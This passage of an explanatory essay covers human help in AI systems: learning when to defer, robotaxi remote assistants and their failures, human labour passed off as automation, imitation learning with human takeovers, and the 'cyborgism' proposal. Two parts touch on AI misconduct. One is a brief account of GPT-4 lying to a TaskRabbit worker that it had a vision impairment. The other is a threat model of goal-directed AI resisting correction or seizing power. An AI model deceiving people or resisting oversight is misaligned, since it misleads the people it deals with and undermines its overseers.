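| Defer half of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones | about 64 | 95 |

Half of the possible benefit therefore depends on the router, even with the same machine and the same person. Each question about a hard case prevents 0.3 errors on average. If an error costs $20, the question is worth up to $6. A question about an easy case adds 0.06 errors on average, so it isn't worth asking even if the person works for free.

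The example also assumes that the person finds hard cases no harder than easy ones. This is often false, because bad lighting or ambiguous wording can cause both the person and the machine to make mistakes. If the person errs on 30 per cent of the hard cases, deferring all of them leaves 66 errors instead of 46.

### Learning whom to trust with a case

An assistant that asks a person whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold considers only its own chance of error, so it may refer a case it has a 30 per cent chance of getting wrong to a person with a 50 per cent chance. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the machine to take the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. If the machine is equally uncertain about two cases, but the person has a good record on one type and a poor record on the other, the machine should defer only the first.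 In their experiments with simulated decision-makers, this could make the combined decisions more accurate and fairer, even when the simulated decision-makers were biased or inconsistent.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the choice into an ordinary classification problem with one extra answer. If the machine must sort pictures into ten categories, it gets an eleventh option, "defer". The training data contain the correct category *y* for each picture and the category *h* that the person chose. A basic version of the penalty that training tries to reduce is

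−log *P*(*y*) − [*h* = *y*] log *P*(defer),

where *P* is the probability that the machine gives to an option, and the square bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term always rewards the machine for favouring the correct category. The second rewards it for favouring "defer", but only on pictures that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this penalty leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best guess. A designer can add a charge for the person's time.

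The method needs a record of the person's answers to similar cases, including cases that the machine would normally handle itself. It also relies on the person continuing to behave as before. If the person tires, a router trained on the old answers will keep sending cases at the old rate. Kamar writes more generally that human helpers, unlike computing resources, "do not come with a specification".

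When the machine can ask several people, it must also decide how many to ask. Kamar's main example is CrowdSynth, a system tested on Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify images of galaxies and other objects. CrowdSynth learned from past data how accurate each volunteer and the automated image analysis were. For each image, it then weighed the long-term value of one more opinion against the cost of getting it. It reached the original project's maximum accuracy with 47 per cent of the volunteers.

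The phrase "long-term" matters because the simple rule can undervalue a single answer. Suppose the machine assigns an 80 per cent probability to a galaxy being a spiral, and each volunteer is independently right 70 per cent of the time. If one volunteer disagrees, that probability falls to about 63 per cent and the machine still chooses "spiral". A single answer could therefore never change the decision, so a program that looks only one step ahead would not ask for it. But if two volunteers both disagreed, the probability would fall to about 42 per cent and the choice would change. Asking two volunteers therefore lowers the expected error from 20 to 17.4 per cent. Kamar describes planning methods that estimate the value of such sequences, which is difficult because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of answers.

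### What driverless cars ask

Driverless cars on public roads now request help from remote staff. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about these staff. The published replies describe people who answer questions and suggest routes, while the vehicle's software keeps control of the driving. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might request advice.

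At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a simple request may be to check whether someone is in the car or whether the seats are clean. More complex requests are for a path around an obstacle. Each request goes to an agent qualified for that type of question, who then returns to a common pool rather than watching a particular car. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a reply takes seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before the reply arrives.

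The companies differ in how much they let people do.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Direct movement of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, reboot the system, move the car a short distance | As a last resort, temporary control at up to 10 mph |
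| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph; as of February 2026, nobody had done so outside training |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, though some will be parked or charging. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 an hour for each agent on duty. Waymo keeps its own ratio of staff to cars confidential. These figures are going out of date quickly. The company served six American cities in February, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counted 15 in November.

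About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Signals typically take 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats this as a serious safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's agents do not steer, and an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when a person needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer. The delay matters more at Tesla if someone takes direct control, although the low speed limit reduces the danger.

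A remote agent can do more than respond to a car's requests. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, suggests that this protection depends on the question the car sends. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an empty Waymo car that stopped on 12 January, as Texas law required, for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without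 injuring anyone.

A car can check some advice against its own sensors. In a video published by Waymo, one of its cars delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it, which the car can detect without the agent's help. In Austin, however, the car asked the agent about the same fact it needed to know to recognize a wrong answer. It could reject advice, but that gave little protection because it had no confident judgment of its own to compare with the reply.

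Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. A missing licence is unlikely to be the explanation, because the NTSB placed the agent in Novi, Michigan, and Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines. Outdated information also seems unlikely, since the bus still had its stop signs out when the car drove past, but the investigation had not established a cause. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the stopped bus. Human judgment was therefore a poor standard in this case, and the car would have done better to stay where it was.

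A second opinion might have caught the mistake, but it would have taken a few more seconds and another agent's time. That would be worthwhile for a stationary car beside a bus full of children, but not for every question about a dirty seat. The loss from an error, *L*, varies enormously between these questions, so a sensible checking rule has to vary with it.

### When the answers stop coming

A car should still be able to do something safe when no one answers its request for help. Aurora requires that a truck be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered. Waymo's cars are meant to find a place to pull over if they lose contact, and the company can shift work between its four centres if one fails. Zoox can transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available when its staff are too busy.

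These measures suit cases where one car loses its connection or one office fails. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out at once. Waymo's cars already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But confirmation requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and delayed replies added to the congestion.

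A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute, which is more than enough when 100 arrive. If the lights go out and requests rise to 250 a minute, the queue grows by 110 every minute, even though the agents are as fast and accurate as before. After ten minutes the queue contains 1,100 requests, and a car that joins the end will wait almost eight minutes.

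San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, gave a much harsher account than Waymo did. It reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo told the city that the surge had also slowed its answers on the telephone line for emergency crews, so the shortage of people delayed both the cars and those trying to move them.

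Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, although the software's policy on when to ask for help also contributed to overwhelming the staff. The deferral rule above treats the cost of a question, *c*, as fixed. During the blackout, *c* rose because each question lengthened the wait for every car behind it in the queue. A car that compared only its own doubt with the usual value of *c* would therefore ask too often, at a time when the other cars were asking too.

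Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer checks, which means relying more on the cars' software. It told the city that it had also begun to rank operational problems by priority. Hiring more staff would be another solution, but an expensive one if they sit idle until the next blackout.

Answering each car quickly may not be enough. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff receive each request as a separate problem. The system needs a person who can see the whole street.

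Stopping may be a safe fallback for one car's passengers, but it can cause a public emergency when a hundred cars do it in the middle of the road. In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said 100 or more robotaxis in the Chinese city were affected. Police blamed a system failure, and their explanation did not implicate remote staff. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the authorities then halted new licences for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision within set areas.

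### AI agents that hire people

An AI system can try to hire a person for steps it cannot do itself. In an early demonstration, during safety tests before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher helped the model use the website, although the story spread as proof that AI could recruit people by itself. The test therefore showed more about whether the model would deceive someone than about whether it could hire help on its own.

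In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for AI agents to hire people. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and software can search the listings and offer work through a programming interface. Jobs can include collecting a parcel, photographing a place or attending a meeting. In principle, this lets an agent make the function call described above and pay the person who carries it out.

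The site attracted wide publicity and a very large number of sign-ups within weeks, but a sign-up shows only that someone would like to be hired. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, joined that month and mainly found work promoting AI companies. If a person sets up an agent to hand out advertisements, that person is still the one who wants them handed out, and the service resembles an ordinary job board where a program fills in the form.

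Better evidence of real use would be a count of paid, completed jobs that the software chose itself because it needed the results. A record of how often it detected bad work would also help. A program can check a typed column of figures against its total, but a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep does not show that it is the right parcel. Sending a second person to look would add the same kinds of costs as find-fix-verify, plus travel. The interface for hiring people exists, but the early publicity is weak evidence that agents depend on it for much useful work.

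### Human labour sold as automation

Customers often do not see the people who answer a machine's requests. It is deception if a company sells those people's work as the machine's. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. The company promised that its app would complete purchases on retail websites automatically. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that the automation rate was above 90 per cent when it was effectively zero. Prosecutors alleged that contractors, many of them in a call centre in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand while Saniger raised more than $40 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, also filed a civil case. The indictment's claims are allegations and do not carry the weight of a court's findings.

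In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders and had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take them. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders required human intervention. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Part of the confusion was over whose intervention counted, since an order could reach the kitchen without help from anyone in the restaurant while a worker in another country corrected it through a headset or keyboard. This might look like automation to the restaurant and may still save it money, but the number of orders completed without restaurant staff is a poor measure of what the software can do.

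When human help is hidden, outsiders cannot estimate a system's own ability from its results. Suppose an ordering service gets 97 per cent of orders right but does not reveal that people handle 70 per cent of them, with 98 per cent accuracy. In every hundred orders, people get 68.6 right and the software gets 28.4 of the remaining 30 right. Nobody knows how the software would have done on the 70 that people handled, so its unaided success rate could be anywhere from 28.4 per cent, if it would have failed at all of them, to 98.4 per cent, if it would have got them all right. The low end is more plausible if people receive the difficult orders, but an outsider can infer almost nothing about the unaided rate from the 97 per cent figure.

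Concealment can distort forecasts too. A company that hires better workers may appear to have improved its software. Investors may expect each extra order to cost almost nothing, although more orders require more human labour. A researcher who compares the service with other AI systems will credit it with abilities that belong to its staff. The assisted evaluation proposed by Feng and colleagues, which starts with no human help, avoids these errors only if the tester knows about the helpers and can exclude them from the test.

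Unlike Nate and Presto, the driverless-car companies openly acknowledge having remote staff, but all seven refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often these people help. Waymo argued that the number of requests would be a poor measure of its system's performance, because the car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the answers that change what a car does. Markey had also asked for the proportion of answers that do so, which Waymo withheld as a trade secret.

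## The person standing in for a part that is still being trained

When a remote agent tells a Waymo car that its seats are clean, the answer mainly lets the car start its next trip. Developers also save a stand-in's answers and train software to give the same ones, so that it can eventually replace the person.

### A teacher in place of an untrained part

In 2011, Herd, Urland, Mingus and O'Reilly proposed training an AGI with stand-ins of this kind. They observed that the only known path to general intelligence is the one people take, and they considered several ways a human teacher could help a machine follow it. The teacher could work much as a teacher of people does, and could also inspect and change the learner's internal representations. The closest combination of human and machine was what they called a human-AI hybrid learning system, in which the teacher produces the outputs that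 an untrained part of the machine should produce once it is fully trained.

The person's outputs serve as training examples for the untrained part. They also give the other parts more useful information to work with. All the parts can therefore learn while the system does things it could not yet do without the person.

The proposal draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the set of tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. A child who cannot finish a jigsaw alone may finish it if an adult finds the edge pieces, and will get practice fitting the rest. Educators call such temporary help scaffolding and reduce it as the learner improves.

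An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter for a machine. Suppose a robot that clears tables has four parts, which recognise objects, choose the next step, plan a grasp and move the arm. The robot succeeds only if all four work, and they fail independently. Three of them each work 90 per cent of the time, but the part that chooses the next step works only 30 per cent of the time, so the robot succeeds 22 per cent of the time (0.9³ × 0.3). If a person chooses the next step instead, and is right 95 per cent of the time, the robot succeeds 69 per cent of the time (0.9³ × 0.95).

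The person helps train the later parts of the system even before the robot's success rate matters. The grasp planner gets useful practice only when the object has been recognised correctly and the next step is sensible. Both conditions are met in 27 per cent of attempts without the person and in about 86 per cent with the person.

Developers could avoid the problem by training each part separately. In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett list this among nine ways to tutor an artificial learner, but they warn that context can matter when the parts are recombined. Another is teleoperation, in which the tutor temporarily controls the learner's actions, as a tennis coach might move a pupil's arm. They tried teleoperation on a simple program that had to cross a grid or solve a sliding puzzle, and forcing the right moves greatly reduced the training it needed. They offered these results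 as illustrations and did not claim that any method was generally better than another.

Most of the practical evidence comes from robots, and it fits the 2011 proposal only loosely, because a person who takes over a robot usually replaces its whole controller for a few seconds or minutes rather than a single part of it.

### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

The simplest way to use a stand-in is to record them doing the task and train software to copy them. The software learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what the machine senses into an action. But the recordings contain only situations a competent person gets into. A good driver rarely drifts to the edge of the track, so the software has few examples of how to recover from there.

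Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how badly this can go. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and *ε* the chance that the policy errs at a step, measured in situations that the expert reaches. At each of the *T* steps there is a chance of about *ε* that the policy makes its first mistake. In the worst case, it then finds itself somewhere unfamiliar and gets everything wrong until the end, which can be up to *T* steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

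*T* × *ε* × *T* = *T*²*ε*.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 100 mistakes, so it doesn't rule out failure at every step. Ross and colleagues also cite a worked case in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own prediction. The expected number of mistakes can then reach

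*T*/2 − [1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^(*T*+1)] / (4*ε*) + 1/2.

At a 1 per cent error rate, this gives about half a mistake over 10 steps and nearly 29 over 100, so a task ten times as long produces about 55 times as many mistakes.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the software trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, perhaps with the expert choosing some of the actions.
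3. For every situation that comes up, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
4. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep whichever policy does best in a final check.

The important change is in steps 2 and 3, where the policy's own mistakes determine which situations the expert sees. As a result, the data include the edge of the track and how to get back from it.

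Let *ε* be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every later step. If the expert starts by taking all *T* steps of a run and then hands them to the policy one at a time, each handover adds at most *uε* to the expected cost, so handing over all of them adds at most *uTε*. With 100 steps, a 1 per cent error rate and *u* = 1, this limit is one mistake.

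Comparing one mistake with 100 makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because one error rate is measured on the expert's laps and the other on the policy's own. A policy that errs 1 per cent of the time on the expert's laps may err more often on its own. The linear bound also requires the training method to do almost as well, on average, as the best single policy would have done in hindsight, and some policy of the chosen type must be able to copy the expert accurately across all the situations in the data. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*. Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. If a robot drops a glass at the first step, no expert can undo the damage, so *u* may be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

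Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person demonstrating the steering. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Plain imitation did not improve with more of the person's laps, because most laps were alike. DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 data points, in each round. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off, while a policy trained with an earlier interactive method still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

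In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get away. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where accuracy per letter rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. Each prediction affected only a small part of the next input, so errors had less chance to compound.

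### Whether plain imitation is as bad as that

Later theory weakened the general case for DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the model more when it gives the expert's action a lower probability. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one policy covers every step, the error bound grows only linearly with the length of the task. Asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this without further assumptions. The quadratic growth came partly from how earlier researchers had set up the learning problem.

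Robots are a harder case because the result depends on the software matching the expert's choices exactly. That is possible when it picks a word or a chess move, but a joint angle can take any value in a range, so the software will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for smooth policies without complicated randomness, the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine naturally settles after a small disturbance. Policies that plan several actions at once can avoid the problem in such stable systems, and so can sufficiently varied demonstrations. But if small disturbances grow by themselves, there are tasks that no method can learn safely just by watching an expert.

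Corrections therefore seem more valuable for a robot arm than for a program that writes text. Foster and colleagues themselves expect that interacting with an expert often helps in practice, and they think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to show why.

### Taking over from a robot

DAgger requires the expert to name the right action in every situation, which is hard for someone who isn't controlling the robot. Robot researchers more often use a variant, human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over when the robot is about to fail. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) explains that this is useful because a takeover shows what the policy should have done when it was going wrong, and a robot trying random movements might almost never discover the same recovery.

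A single takeover in *PAKT* (2026) works like this:

1. The person holds down a button, which pauses the policy.
2. The controller resets its target to the arm's actual position, so that the arm is less likely to jerk.
3. The person guides the arm by hand or with a SpaceMouse, a small knob that they can push and twist in any direction.
4. The software logs each observation, action and reward.
5. The person lets go, the policy continues, and the log joins both the demonstrations and the robot's record of its own practice.

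Several recent systems combine takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which software tries things out and learns from a reward for success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, gave a robot 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task and then let it practise while a person corrected it. The tasks included assembling a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robot succeeded nearly every time on almost all of them. Policies trained only to imitate people, with the same amount of human data, succeeded about half as often on average, so the robot's own practice accounts for much of the result.

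In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into arm movements. It was first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, before learning any particular task. To teach it to assemble cardboard boxes, the researchers ran two rounds of practice, each with 600 unaided trials and 360 in which an expert could take over. If each of those 360 trials lasted the full ten minutes allowed in the test, watching them would take 60 hours a round. After the two rounds, the robot folded and labelled boxes with about 90 per cent success at each stage. In a separate test, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

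*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, connects a group of robots to one learning program. The robots send in their practice and any human takeovers, and usually receive an updated policy within seconds or tens of seconds, which they start using only between attempts. After three hours, the success rate was 80.5 per cent with one robot and 92.5 per cent with four. But the four robots had collected 12 robot-hours of practice and the single robot only three, so the larger group saves waiting time but does not necessarily save human work.

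| System and task | The person's contribution | Practice | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, assembly and other tasks | 20–30 demonstrations, then takeovers | 1–2.5 hours per task | Nearly perfect on almost all tasks |
| Amin and colleagues, cardboard boxes | Takeovers, success labels and resetting the scene | Two rounds of 960 trials | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
| Amin and colleagues, one T-shirt | Success labels and resetting, no takeovers | Two rounds of 600 trials | 97% |
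| *SOP*, four robots | Optional takeovers | 3 hours | 92.5% |

The T-shirt row is a useful check on how much takeovers contribute. The robot's fault was folding the shirt with its collar facing down, and practice with success labels almost eliminated it. Amin and colleagues consider takeovers most useful for large mistakes and for finding solutions the robot would not try by itself. They are less useful for fine details such as speed.

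### Remote operation as a source of training data

Before a robot can practise sensibly, it needs a reasonable first policy, and producing one takes far more human work than the takeovers do. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes training on about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of real robot. Success on later tasks kept rising as the data grew from 3,000 to about 20,000 hours.

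More hours of the same kind of recording eventually stop helping. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which used recordings of robots under remote control, success in unfamiliar conditions rose from about 60 per cent with 2,005 hours to 71 per cent with 8,475. Another 6,143 hours, about three years of one operator's work at 2,000 hours a year, added nothing. The paper attributes the plateau to a lack of variety in the scenes. Success rose to 74 per cent with the addition of nearly 46,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands.

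This kind of video can be collected without a robot, and so can data from hand-held grippers, which record how a person moves while picking things up. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used such grippers for its first stage of training and had more than 100,000 hours of recorded movements in all. People still supply the examples, but a smaller share may come from remote operators working through robots.

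Some companies hope to collect the missing variety in customers' homes. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, makes a humanoid robot called NEO, which costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) describes a business model in which AI handles some of the tasks, remote human operators handle the rest, and the company uses data from the homes to make the robot more autonomous. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

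When NEO's operator loads the dishwasher, the customer gets help today, as from a called-on helper, and the recording may train the part that will load it next year. The customer has to let a stranger see into the kitchen, and Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes the resulting doubts about privacy. The arrangement also works commercially only if the operators' share of the work falls. An operator who controls one robot at a time must be paid for every hour of chores, and $499 a month would not cover those wages for long.

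Promotional videos are a poor guide to that share. According to 钟, engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements in a demonstration. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all from one company, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and none stated when a person was steering.

### Signals a person cannot supply

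In a hybrid learning system, a person who stands in for a missing part must produce the same kind of output as that part. This is easy if the output is a sentence. The model that Amin and colleagues trained writes its next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before it moves. A person could watch the cameras and type that sentence instead. The rest of the model would receive the kind of text it normally receives, and developers could keep the sentence as a training example.

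But the part that produces the movements also uses activations, the long lists of numbers passed between the model's layers, and no person knows what those numbers should be. Bieger and colleagues similarly note that a chess teacher can make a move for a student but cannot make the student's brain take the steps that lead to it. The 2011 proposal therefore suits machines whose parts exchange things that people understand. A single large network trained to turn camera images into movements has few places where a person could stand in for a part, which may be why people take over the whole robot instead.

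Some parts also work too fast for a person to stand in for them. The same model sends joint positions to the arms 50 times a second, so about ten commands go out in the 200 milliseconds or so that a person needs to react to something they see. An operator can still guide an arm with a continuous hand movement, but could not decide on each command separately. Supplying the sub-task sentence is a more realistic job for a person because it changes less often.

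Because people react slowly, they may also take over too late, after the robot has already dropped a cup, for example. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows the robot's planned movement in the real workspace before the robot carries it out, so that the person can take over before the mistake. The software saves the rejected plan and pairs it with what the person did from the same position. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the person's version. The preview gives the person more time to act, but they still have to recognise a bad plan.

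### Copied errors

Training on a person's corrections assumes the corrections are good. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely, who each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers compared every corrective action with the robot's own choice, using a reference measure of how well the task could still go after each action. The person's action was better in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. Every participant was also less efficient when taking over than when demonstrating the task from the start.

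This is a problem for methods that treat every correction as right. Amin and colleagues' software marks all corrective actions as good, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct well. At the rates in *Q-OIL*, 30 to 48 per cent of the actions marked good would be no better than the robot's own. Those rates may not apply here, because the operators in the box experiment were experts working with real robots. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts vary in how well they do it.

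Robots with more joints are harder to take over smoothly. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples from the start. It cites research on robot hands in which a mismatch between the robot's pose and the operator's caused sudden jumps, and the robot performed worse afterwards.

One solution is to learn less from what the person did and more from the fact that they stepped in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of a takeover as a penalty for the robot. The policy learns to avoid whatever led the person to take over, even if the rescue was clumsy. The method still relies on human judgment, but now about when to step in. In *Q-OIL*, people tended to intervene when the robot stalled, so a robot that moved steadily towards the wrong cup might get no penalty.

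### Taking the person out

Developers using DAgger can reduce the expert's control on a schedule. If the expert's share halves each round, the expert chooses every action in the first round, half in the second and about 3 per cent in the sixth. In the Mario test, this schedule did slightly better than ending the expert's control after the first round, with an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert moves freed Mario from places where an early policy would have stayed stuck, which made the data more varied. Reducing the expert's share by only a tenth each round slowed learning considerably.

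*UniIntervene++* also gives the supervisor's job to software. A second program learns when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to return control. The person's role changes from stand-in to safety backstop on the loop.

To decide whether a takeover system still needs its person, running the robot with nobody at the controls is a better test than counting interventions, because a bored supervisor also intervenes rarely. *ReF-HIL* (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, using 20 demonstrations per task and further corrections, and separately tested the finished policies without human intervention. These tests correspond to the unaided round in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation.

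A hybrid learning system needs such a test even more, because the person may have changed what the other parts learned. Suppose the part of the table-clearing robot that chooses the next step has improved from 30 to 85 per cent. If the other three parts still work 90 per cent of the time, the robot should succeed in 62 per cent of attempts without the person. But those parts have practised on the person's choices and have never seen the new part's mistakes or its odd but acceptable choices. If each drops to 80 per cent as a result, the robot succeeds in only 44 per cent. This is the kart driver's problem occurring between parts of one machine, and a similar remedy should help. The new part can make some of the choices early, while the person is still there to correct them.

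People may still be needed after takeovers end. Amin and colleagues note that their system relies on people to label each attempt as a success or failure and to reset the scene before the next one. Until software can do those jobs too, a robot that folds shirts without help will still need someone to unfold them so it can keep practising.

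## The person who supplies goals and direction

When a person stands in for an unfinished part of a machine, developers usually intend to finish that part later. Some AI-safety researchers, however, have proposed deliberately not building the part that sets goals and steers the work towards them. A person would do that job for as long as a machine that did it seemed too dangerous to build.

Their argument runs as follows:

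1. The main danger from advanced AI comes from systems that pursue goals of their own, because such a system may resist correction or take power from people.
2. A model can be very useful without pursuing goals of its own.
3. A person can supply the goals and do the steering.
4. Researchers should therefore build tools that make a person better at steering, and avoid teaching machines to steer themselves.

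Even when people supply the goals, someone with bad goals could do a lot of damage with a powerful AI tool, so the plan relies on people's aims being better than a machine's, or at least easier to understand.

The claim that a model can be useful without goals looks the least secure. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus made a detailed case for leaving goals to people, but they admit that usefulness and agency are hard to separate. A more accurate Wikipedia is more useful without being any more of an agent. A missile's designer, however, can improve its shape and aim only so far, because nobody can predict the wind exactly. Beyond that point, greater accuracy requires an onboard computer that corrects the course towards the target, which moves a little goal-directed behaviour from the person to the machine.

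### The pieces that language models lacked

Kees and janus wanted to speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. They expected powerful autonomous agents to eventually take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it, and they wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible done first. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which people would mostly oversee automated research assistants. Kees and janus thought building such assistants would bring the danger closer, because a good assistant needs the same abilities as an agent.

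Kees and janus wrote mainly about base models, which are trained only to predict the next piece of text. If you give a base model the opening of a detective story, it continues the story. If you give it a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, because documents that contain one question often contain others. They listed four weaknesses that made these models poor assistants, and argued that a person could make each one useful.

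| What the models lacked | The weakness in an assistant | The advantage to a person who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The text wanders instead of converging on a result | The model follows almost any change of direction |
| Long-term coherence | The model loses the thread, and one mistake makes others more likely | A new prompt gives a fresh start, while people struggle to forget an unproductive approach |
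| Grounding in reality | The model has only general knowledge and whatever the prompt contains | It can reason from false or impossible assumptions and write as many different characters |
| Robustness | Quality varies widely | A rare excellent idea is valuable if someone picks it out |

Kees and janus called the model's weaknesses the "missing pieces" of an autonomous agent and wanted a person to supply those pieces, whereas a company selling an assistant would treat the weaknesses as faults to repair. The person would provide the goal, remember what came before, check the text against the real world and discard the bad passages. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI-safety company whose staff helped develop the idea, named this approach "cyborgism".

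They also had a practical reason for using base models. Training on human ratings can turn a base model into a polite assistant, but in their view it also narrows the range of what the model writes and makes the model more goal-directed. The user then has to work through preferences hidden inside the network.

Kees and janus also objected to machines that only take orders or answer questions. In a classification they borrowed from the writer Scott Alexander, a "genie" carries out one command and waits for the next. It needs every skill that an agent needs. An "oracle" only answers questions, but to answer a hard one it must break the question into smaller ones, keep track of them and know the relevant facts. They argued that the research needed to build an oracle would also help someone build an agent. They did not try to settle whether a finished oracle would be safe.

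### Steering text with Loom

Their main example of a suitable tool was Loom, a program for writing with a language model in a branching tree. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The person writes an opening, and the model produces several continuations.
2. The person reads them and picks one to extend, perhaps adding a sentence.
3. The model produces several new continuations, using the chosen branch as its context.
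4. If every continuation is poor, the person goes back to an earlier point and tries again from there.

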